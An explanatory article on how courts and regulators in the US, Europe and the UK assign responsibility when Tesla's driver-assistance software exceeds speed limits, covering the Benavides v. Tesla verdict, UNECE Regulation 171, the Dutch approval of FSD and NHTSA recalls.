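Suppose a Tesla on the Standard profile drives at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and hits a cyclist while its driver is looking at a phone. This raises three separate legal questions.

The first legal question is whether the driver committed a traffic offence. The state brings this case, and the driver can be guilty of speeding even if nobody is hurt. The second is whether the driver was negligent. An injured cyclist can sue the driver for failing to take reasonable care, but has to prove that this failure caused the injury.

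The third is product liability, under which the cyclist can sue Tesla for selling a defective car. In many American states this liability is *strict*, meaning that the cyclist does not have to prove that Tesla was careless, only that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. Florida's courts use two tests for a defective design:

- Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could foresee.
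- Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.

Neither test requires a manufacturer to build the safest car possible or to pay for every accident.

An injury can have more than one legal cause, so the manufacturer can be liable even if the driver is guilty. The driver can be fined and both can be ordered to pay damages for the same crash, and a jury may divide the damages by each party's share of the fault.

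Product liability would not normally help the driver in Parker, because it covers injury and damage, not fines. An owner who wanted Tesla to pay a speeding ticket would need another argument, such as misleading advertising. A federal judge in California allowed a misleading-advertising claim to proceed in May 2025, finding the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The driver in that case died when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine at about 70 mph. Tesla settled the case confidentially in September 2026, so no jury decided whether the name had misled anyone.

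### Benavides v. Tesla

One case against Tesla reached a verdict, and it depended partly on a driver overriding the car's speed limit. The account below is based on the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, an unlit rural road with one lane in each direction. Autopilot was on. Its cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph. The pedal was down by less than 20%, and the car kept steering itself. A message on the display warned that cruise control would not brake.

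About a minute later, McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, which an attentive driver could have seen from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. The Tesla drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

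McGee admitted not watching the road and accepted responsibility for driving safely. McGee knew that the car would not stop at stop signs, but testified to having expected it to stop for a parked car.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot had made McGee's inattention both likely and dangerous. They pointed to three missing features, summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla:

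- **Geofencing** would have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.
- **Camera monitoring** would have checked whether the driver was looking at the road. The 2019 car checked only for hands on the wheel.
- **Wider automatic braking** would have covered obstacles outside the car's lane.

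The evidence on monitoring was especially awkward for Tesla. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switches off for the rest of the drive because the driver has ignored its warnings. McGee often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did little to restrict it. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns. Tesla's current manual describes a similar penalty, a week's suspension after five strikeouts. This suggests that Moore's idea was workable, though a later improvement does not prove that the earlier design was defective.

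Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds, with hands on the wheel, and so was driving without help from cruise control. Tesla had tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and found that none would have avoided the collision. McGee drove the road every week and always had to brake for the stop sign there, so disabling Autopilot on that road might have changed nothing. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded before the trial that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and that restricting it to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

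The two sides also disagreed about the warnings. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, saw no evidence for Tesla's claim that Autopilot had the industry's most robust warnings against misuse, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

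### The damages and the appeal

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owes 33% of that. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer instead of compensating a victim. The $129 million figure comes from dividing the compensation Tesla owes, as listed by CarComplaints, by 0.33.

| | Full loss ($ million) | Owed by Tesla ($ million) |
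|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | 59.00 | 19.47 |
| Angulo | 70.00 | 23.10 |
| Punitive damages | – | 200.00 |
| Total | 129.00 | 242.57 |

Early reports, such as those listed on Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, put the verdict at $329 million by adding the punitive damages to the full compensatory damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) notes that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

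Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

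The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault. The plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings cannot have been that reckless. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

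Even if the court upholds some punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida ordinarily caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla calculates the cap from its own $42.57 million share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million instead, the cap would be $387 million, and the award would be below it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its share, which would reduce its total bill to about $85 million.

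Tesla's supporters object to the finding of fault as well. The Chamber warns that if adding one safety feature requires a company to add several more, companies will leave out the first. It also points out that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane may brake for hazards that do not exist and cause a crash behind it. These objections to the braking theory are reasonable, but they are weaker against the monitoring theory, because Tesla already knew from its own records that McGee kept ignoring the warnings.

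Florida state senator Tom Leek introduced a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

### If the software had chosen 62 mph

McGee chose the speed in this crash, and Tesla's software would have driven at 45 mph, so the verdict does not establish that a manufacturer is liable when its software speeds. It also does not establish that a car must prevent the driver from exceeding the software's speed cap with the accelerator, because the plaintiffs' case was about what Autopilot allowed McGee to ignore. The jury did not say which of the alleged defects it accepted.

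The case shows that a driver who overrides the car's speed ceiling does not necessarily take on all of the fault. McGee was speeding, was not looking and had a foot on the accelerator, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. With FSD's current profiles, Tesla would often be unable to use its best argument, that the driver was pressing the accelerator. It could not use that argument if, for example, the Standard profile drove at 60 in a 50 zone while nobody was touching the pedals.

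However, two of the plaintiffs' three theories would be harder to use against a new Tesla. Its cabin camera monitors the driver's attention, and its manual permits FSD on any type of road, so the driver would not be using it where Tesla had advised against it. A plaintiff would need a new theory that software is defectively designed if it exceeds a known speed limit.

Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff would have to name a reasonable alternative, and Tesla has built one. Version 13 let the driver set a maximum speed, and the European version still does. Tesla argued about the 2019 Model S that no car on the market had the missing feature, but it could not argue that here. It could cite its collision rates to argue that the profiles are reasonably safe without a driver-set maximum, and it could argue that a driver who dislikes the speed can pick Sloth, the default.

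The consumer-expectation test would probably be easier to meet with Standard than with Mad Max, because someone who selects Standard may well expect the car to drive at a legal speed, especially after reading that FSD does "the right thing". Tesla would answer that its manual corrects that impression and that the driver can see the speed on the screen.

The plaintiff would also have to prove that the extra speed mattered. If a cyclist swerved into the car's path 5 metres ahead, the collision would have happened even at 50, though it might have been less severe. If the cyclist was 35 metres ahead, an attentive driver could have stopped in time at 50 but not at 60.

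The car's logs should contain evidence of who chose the speed. In Benavides, they included the accelerator's position and timestamps to the millisecond. But the manufacturer has better access to this data than the driver or the victim, and the two sides in Benavides fought over it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up. In its motion, Tesla notes that the judge found no bad faith, but complains that the jury heard the accusation anyway. To prove that the software was speeding, a driver needs reliable access to those records.

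There are few verdicts so far. Tesla has settled several fatal cases shortly before trial, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian killed by a car using FSD, according to IT之家.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the Parker driver's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with only limited control absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, reacted wrongly. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how automation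 had left them unprepared.

A better comparison for cars is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver supervising it was looking away. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

One reply is that a supervising driver can always slow down, which is a stronger argument for speeding than for most failures of automation. The pilots of Flight 447 had minutes to diagnose a confusing emergency, and a driver whose car swerves may have only a second. A driver whose car settles at 64 in a 45 zone has enough time to read the speedometer and brake. The driver also chose to turn the system on and could have chosen a slower profile. If the Parker driver simply let the car speed, calling that driver a crumple zone applies the idea too broadly.

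The idea fits much better when a driver trusts a misread limit on the screen, or looks down for a few seconds while the car accelerates. In both cases the law would ordinarily hold the driver responsible for a speed that the driver neither chose nor knew to be illegal. The manufacturer can foresee such lapses. Benavides partly answers Elish, because the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla instead of putting it all on the driver. But that verdict took a death, expert witnesses and six years, and nobody goes to such lengths to contest a speeding ticket.

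There is also a practical argument for shifting some of the cost of fines to Tesla. A fine may persuade one driver to pick a slower profile, whereas Tesla can slow every car on Standard with a single update. Tesla has less reason to do so if only drivers pay, though making it pay every fine would give drivers less reason to supervise. A lawmaker could divide the cost according to who chose the speed. The manufacturer would pay when its software exceeded the limit unprompted, and the driver would pay after pressing the accelerator or setting an offset. Every disputed case would require the car's records. Responsibility would still be hard to assign when a driver selects Hurry, because the driver has asked to go faster but not by how much.

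### When the person is no longer the driver

With automated driving, there is little reason to blame the person at the wheel, because that person need not watch the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts this into law. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be able to travel "safely and legally", which includes an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. FSD (Supervised) could not qualify, however well it drove, because it depends on a supervising driver.

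The person in the driving seat of an authorised car becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, including speeding. The user must still make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts, and must take over when the car signals them to, if it gives enough time. The immunity ends when that time runs out. If the car speeds while driving itself, the regulator can investigate the company, fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation. Victims claim compensation from the car's insurer under a 2018 act, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

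Most of this system is not yet operating. The government plans to start it in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. As of December 2026, a British motorist therefore cannot use the new immunity against a speeding charge.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after watching it make an illegal U-turn, but had no one to ticket. State legislators had already passed a bill to address this problem, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

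The notice carries no automatic fine, unlike a speeding ticket. Its effect depends on the department, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. If the department acts on the notices, that threat could matter far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars to a company with hundreds of cars running the same software. A Californian whose Tesla speeds on FSD (Supervised) still gets an ordinary ticket, because there is a person in the driving seat.

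## How United Nations and European rules treat the driver's speed setting

Besides enforcing speed limits on the road, public authorities in Europe decide in advance what speeds a car's controls may offer, because a manufacturer needs type approval before it can put a new system on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW explained when it approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 that American manufacturers certify their own cars and the authorities check them later. Tesla could therefore remove the driver's maximum speed setting in the United States with a software update, but it needed a regulator's agreement to offer a speed offset in Europe.

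Manufacturers ordinarily get Level 2 systems approved under UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE requires every such system to "provide a means for the driver to set a driver-set maximum speed". Tesla's American profiles would probably fail this requirement, because a driver who picks a profile such as Hurry has not set a maximum speed.

### What the system must do about the speed limit

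UNECE words a system's duties in three ways. "Shall" means the system must always do what is required, including in every test. "Shall aim to" means it may sometimes fail. "Shall be designed to" means the authority mainly examines the design, because performance is hard to test directly.

The system only has to aim to determine the speed limit for the car's lane, so a car that misreads a 30 sign as 50, as the Tesla in the Belgian test apparently did, does not automatically break the regulation. But the car must always display the limit it has detected and keep its speed within the current maximum.

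UNECE rules allow drivers to set a maximum speed above the detected limit, as long as it is within the range the manufacturer designed the system for and no higher than the national maximum.

When the car exceeds the detected limit, it must show at least a visual signal "for an appropriate duration", which UNECE does not define. A change in the detected limit must also trigger a sound or vibration, but the driver may switch that signal off permanently. A driver who has switched it off and sets 60 in a 50 zone may therefore get only a visual signal under these rules. The EU's requirements for intelligent speed assistance also apply.

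Two rules restrict how long a driver's higher speed lasts. The speed drops automatically when the car reaches a lower limit, and the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit. The table shows how these rules affect a driver who wants to go 10% over the limit on a country road and then enters a town. All speeds are in km/h.

| Detected limit | Maximum if the driver sets 110 at the start | Maximum with a standing 10% offset |
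|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 80 | 80 | 88 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 33 |

Under UNECE's rules, a driver who has set a maximum speed of 110 km/h has to raise the maximum again to exceed the speed limit in a town. With an offset, the driver chooses once how far to exceed the limit, and the car applies that choice at every speed limit sign.

UNECE also allows "technically reasonable tolerances", for example to compensate for speedometer error. The manufacturer has to declare these to the approval authority.

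### Keeping the driver able to intervene

Manufacturers must let the driver override or switch off the system at any time. They must also keep its actions controllable, which means allowing for the time a driver needs to react, even in the middle of a manoeuvre. Acceleration must stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic.

This duty is harder to meet when drivers may take their hands off the wheel. Traficom pointed out in June 2026 that an FSD driver has to move both hands to the wheel before steering, while the wheel may be turning by itself. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom examined what happens when the system makes a sudden mistake or the car loses stability on a slippery road at higher speed. A lower maximum speed would give the driver more time in both situations.

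### Manoeuvres begun by the driver and by the system

A manoeuvre, in UNECE's definition, takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, as in a lane change or a turn. The regulation divides manoeuvres by who begins them:

- In a **driver-initiated** manoeuvre, the driver commands it without any prompting from the system.
- In a **driver-confirmed** manoeuvre, the system proposes it and waits for the driver to agree.
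- In a **system-initiated** manoeuvre, the system gives the driver enough notice to react and then goes ahead.

If the driver commands a lane change, the system only helps to carry it out and need not ensure that it is legal. If the system begins the lane change, the manufacturer must have designed the system to follow national traffic rules. If the system asks for confirmation, there must be a good reason for the proposal, and the system must aim not to propose anything that breaks the rules on signs. The driver remains responsible in every case.

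Driving too fast within a lane is not a manoeuvre, so the distinction does not apply directly to speeding, but the speed rules follow similar reasoning. UNECE lets a driver set a speed above the limit but does not let the system choose one itself. Tesla's Standard profile chooses speeds above the limit in the United States, and Contextual Max Speed can do so in Europe.

The rules on manoeuvres have loosened. Before Regulation 171, UN rules allowed assisted lane changes only on motorways and only after the driver had used the indicator, ETSC explained in 2023. The regulation's original text left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. According to Traficom, authorities can now also approve hands-off systems for motorways.

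ETSC's *Briefing* on the later amendments to the regulation warned that the new rules push Europe towards cars that seem to drive themselves but still need perfect human supervision. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC told RDW that the functions of Tesla's FSD went beyond what even the second series of these amendments would allow.

### The choice UN experts made in September 2023

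UNECE's working party on automated vehicles settled the main question about speed a year before the regulation took effect. The Russian representative, speaking for the group drafting the text, asked the meeting for guidance and offered two options. UNECE's record identifies them only by number, but the speakers' positions show that Option 1 let the driver decide the speed, while Option 2 held the assistance to the limit it detected.

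The carmakers' association OICA, the European Commission's research centre, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom favoured the driver's choice. Norway supported option 2, and ETSC offered the accelerator override as a compromise.

The working party chose option 1. The record includes no vote count or agreed reason, but four large car-producing countries and the Commission's researchers took the same position as the industry. The earlier comparison of traffic speeds showed that the research was a weak basis for the decision.

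The finished regulation lets the driver choose a speed, but it also provides for an automatic drop when the speed limit falls and bans default offsets. France and Germany were therefore not necessarily inconsistent when they supported option 1 in 2023 and objected to Tesla's 50% offset in 2026. They had backed a driver's right to set a speed, which the regulation does not extend to a standing margin above the limit.

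### The exemption in Article 39

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 governs how the EU approves new cars. Tesla's system reached European roads through Article 39, which sets out a separate procedure for new technology that does not meet existing requirements. The applicant has to show that the technology provides at least as much safety and environmental protection as those requirements would.

The authority can first grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country. Other member states can choose to recognise it. For approval throughout the EU, the European Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles (TCMV), in which the member states vote. According to RDW, Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

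According to Traficom, Tesla needed exemptions for hands-off driving away from motorways and for the contextual speed setting, along with individual exemptions for its end-to-end software.

The main difficulty is deciding what "at least as safe" means for a single feature. A system with strict driver monitoring and quick braking could be safer overall than its competitors and still become more dangerous when the driver adds an offset. Good braking can make up for the offset if regulators compare whole systems, but Tesla has to justify the offset separately if they assess its own effect on safety.

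### What RDW tested

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km that test cars had driven in Europe with FSD against data from recent Teslas without it.

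RDW based its conclusion on the whole system and gave particular weight to driver monitoring. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks the system for a while. In April, RDW said this monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, it had adopted the more cautious wording "at least as safe", which is enough for Article 39.

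The approval soon faced criticism. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW and the Swedish authorities safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's figures alone. It said its own data experts had reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and that it had checked how Tesla collected the data. Outsiders still cannot repeat the comparison, because RDW withholds some information that manufacturers consider commercially sensitive. RDW also warned that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which is a good reason to give Tesla's North American collision rates less weight in the European debate.

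After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla gives for manual driving in Europe, drivers would have roughly four major collisions over that distance. RDW did not define "relevant". Zero would be encouraging if RDW counted every serious collision, but much less surprising if it counted only those the system caused.

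TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that RDW had still not needed to intervene over a relevant incident by late November. An incident record cannot show how often the cars were speeding.

### Sweden's objection and the reply about responsibility

Swedish officials noticed the speed functions within days. On 15 April, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency wrote in an email of being "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed FSD to speed. Reuters obtained the email, and Electrek reported on it.

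The Swedish Transport Administration wrote the letter of 30 April opposing the speeding function, but a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, approves vehicles and represents Sweden on the committee. The Agency raised its concerns with Tesla and RDW, including in a two-hour meeting on 4 June, but told Reuters later that month that it was still working out the Swedish position. According to Claims Journal, a spokesperson for the Administration expected Sweden to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function. The letter is therefore a strong sign of how Sweden might vote, but it does not commit Sweden to a position.

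Denmark and Estonia accepted the system because the driver remains responsible for keeping to the limit. This is correct as a description of the law, but it does not adequately answer Sweden. UNECE makes the driver responsible under every Level 2 system and still bans default offsets, which would be pointless if the driver's responsibility were enough.

Traficom took the practical arguments for the offset more seriously. One was that the car can read a speed limit as lower than it is. Another, which Tesla had raised with the authorities, was that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceeded it. Traficom noted that any car can exceed the limit, including on cruise control, and that FSD, unlike cruise control, does not constantly drive at the top of its margin.

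But Traficom also accepted that the offset lets drivers speed deliberately. Speeding is common in Finland, so it expected speeding to be common with FSD too. It asked whether RDW had sufficiently considered a driver who makes the car go exceptionally fast for the conditions, since software based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations outside its training.

France raised concerns in July about how Tesla's FSD manages speed. France later began testing two cars with the system after what Reuters called a constructive exchange with Elon Musk, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*.

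### Whether the offset breaks the rules

On 29 September ETSC turned the policy objection into a legal one by claiming that Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed are unlawful. Four paragraphs of Regulation 171 are the most relevant to this claim.

Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 bans default offsets, and Speed Offset as RDW first approved it is hard to reconcile with that ban. The driver chose a percentage, and the car added it to each limit it detected. A setting that applies automatically at every new sign is a default in the ordinary sense of the word. The best defence is that "default" might mean only a setting that carries over from one drive to the next, which would allow an offset that the driver has to choose again on every drive.

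Paragraph 5.3.7.4.7.3.3 is a problem for any offset, however often it resets, because it requires the maximum speed to fall to the new limit when that limit is lower. A car entering a 50 km/h zone from an 80 km/h zone must therefore have a maximum of 50 km/h, but a 10% offset makes it 55 km/h. Tesla could call the extra 5 km/h a technical tolerance, which paragraph 5.3.7.4.10 permits. This might work if the margin corrected for speedometer error, but a driver who selects 10% is choosing to go faster, not allowing for inaccuracy in the equipment.

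Paragraph 5.3.7.4.5 matters most for Contextual Max Speed. Under it, the maximum comes from the driver's setting and the detected limit, not from the speed of other traffic. Tesla could cite another provision in the regulation, which requires the system to aim to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. However, the system only has to aim for this, and it must adapt in a "safety-oriented way". The provision does not override the strict duty to stay within the maximum.

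ETSC has a strong case based on the text of the regulation. The European part of its claim is harder to support from the rules on intelligent speed assistance alone, because those rules let a driver using ordinary cruise control stay above the limit after a short warning.

The most important reply to ETSC's objection is that Article 39 exists for systems that do not comply, so a breach of Regulation 171 is the reason to request an exemption and cannot by itself be a reason to refuse one. This reply works for Contextual Max Speed, which Traficom describes as a departure from current law. It is less certain for Speed Offset, because Traficom compares it to cruise control and does not name it among the departures. ETSC's objection stands if RDW did not exempt the offset from the ban. If RDW did exempt it, the dispute is again about whether Tesla has shown that a car with an offset is at least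 as safe as one without.

Tesla's published evidence does not show this, because none of it isolates the offset's effect on crashes.

### Germany's conditions and the November change

Germany sought a smaller offset instead of a legal ruling. In early October, its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that the ministry had reached an agreement with Tesla in September. Tesla would rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving and let it exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. Only the ministry had confirmed the deal at that point, according to *Tesla-FSD* (Schock, 2026). *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bilger also supported rapid approval of the system throughout the EU.

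The new name has some basis in Regulation 171, which discourages manufacturers from marketing a system with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. UNECE's text does not specify a permitted percentage, so Germany's 10% condition was a political compromise between the old 50% and the zero that Sweden's road administration wanted.

On 3 November RDW accepted the new name, the cut from 50% to 10%, and the reset at every start. Contextual Max Speed is presumably among the other speed functions that are now off by default. Cars with Hardware 4 receive the changes through a software update.

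According to 凤凰网, RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system worked or how the car drove, and it informed the nine other EU countries that had by then accepted its approval. It left the approval document unchanged because the conditions of the original approval still applied. The cut, which matters so much to the member states, therefore did not require a new approval. Tesla might be able to reverse it just as easily, unless the EU writes the 10% into its own decision.

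The reset is at least as important as the lower figure, because it brings the function closer to the narrow reading of "default". But during a drive, the car still adds the margin at every sign.

The change therefore meets Germany's condition but not Sweden's or ETSC's.

San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The requirement matters mainly in Germany, which has motorways without a speed limit. In most of the EU, the highest limit is 130 km/h or lower, and a Level 2 system may not assist above that limit. The car also warns inattentive drivers earlier than before.

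Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 12 November, nine days after RDW announced the lower cap (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). Traficom had suggested in June that discussions among member states might lead to changes in the system's features. Given the timing, the cap may have helped, but Traficom also had other concerns, such as overtaking on winding roads.

### The vote

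EU-wide approval needs votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Sweden and France together have less than a fifth of the population, so they cannot block the approval on their own.

Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval by 2 December, most recently Italy. Recognition does not guarantee a country's vote, since Estonia recognised the approval before deciding how to vote. Germany has promised its vote but does not yet allow the system on its roads.

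The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and the draft agenda mentioned a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*).

A vote on that day was still uncertain on 6 December. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission was preparing a draft decision. But Jakobi reports that the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that Musk nevertheless hoped for approval in December. The committee's discussions are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether the remaining changes concern speed.

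If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and the other countries will have to withdraw the approvals they based on it. European drivers would then lose the whole system, not just the offset.

If the member states approve it, the consequences will go beyond Tesla, because Article 40 of the same EU regulation requires the Commission to start adapting the existing rules to the new technology at once. ETSC's April 2026 letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, pointed out that this would mean proposing amendments to Regulation 171. It objected that the member states were making a major policy decision behind closed doors, with no formal way for outside organisations to comment.

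Traficom expects the adaptation to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. If the approved version still includes an offset, the Commission may have to propose relaxing the UN ban on default offsets, and other carmakers could then offer the same 10% offset. The member states could avoid this by approving the steering and hands-off functions without the offset.

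## How American and Chinese regulators treat speed control

Tesla did not need approval from any American authority to remove the driver's maximum speed setting. In the United States, each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, and it can investigate cars already on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

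None of the federal standards limits the speed a Level 2 system may choose or, unlike the UN rules, requires a driver-set maximum.

### Certification by the manufacturer

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat car that has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA began examining the basis for that certification the day service began, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Among other things, the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Under European type approval, an authority would have had to settle that question before Tesla put the car on sale.

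Even a seemingly minor breach of a standard or labelling rule can lead to a recall. In May 2026 Tesla recalled some Model Ys because they might lack the required certification label, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026).

Where no standard exists, as with an assisted car's speed, NHTSA has to rely on its power to act on defects. A car can meet every standard and still be defective if its design or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. The agency usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis before it seeks a recall. Manufacturers often recall the cars without being ordered to once NHTSA has raised a problem.

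### Two recalls over traffic law

Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops is the closest American parallel to a speed profile that exceeds the speed limit. From October 2020, an early version of FSD could pass through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Drivers had to enable this in the settings, and Tesla noted in its description of the Assertive driving style that the car might perform rolling stops. The car would do so only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

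NHTSA officials met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss its rolling-stop function. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. In its recall report, the company wrote that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with rolling stops.

A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars and dealt partly with speed. NHTSA had found that FSD Beta could respond insufficiently to changes in the posted speed limit. The agency was also concerned that the software might not adequately account for drivers setting the car's speed above the limit. In its description of the problem, Tesla mentioned the speed offset that drivers could set. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars and changed the software.

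### Whether the same reasoning covers a speed profile

A profile such as Hurry is similar to the rolling stops: Tesla designed the behaviour, the driver selects it, and traffic law forbids it. Tesla recalled the cars over rolling stops even though drivers were responsible for stopping at the sign and the company knew of no injuries. Driver responsibility and a lack of known injuries would therefore not rule out a recall over speed.

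The speeding may also be more dangerous. With the 1.5-second reaction time and dry-road braking assumed earlier, a car rolling at 5.6 mph stops in about 4 metres, while the Tesla that Fred Lambert recorded at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would have needed 66 metres.

However, these recalls do not bind NHTSA or Tesla in the way a court ruling might. Tesla filed both itself, so no judge decided whether breaking a traffic law makes software defective. Tesla could also argue that Hurry is another way for the driver to ask for more speed, like ordinary cruise control, which has let drivers exceed the limit for decades without NHTSA treating it as a defect.

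That argument is weaker for Standard, whose name does not suggest speeding. Cruise control also holds a speed the driver chose, whereas the rolling stops and the profiles leave the decision to the software.

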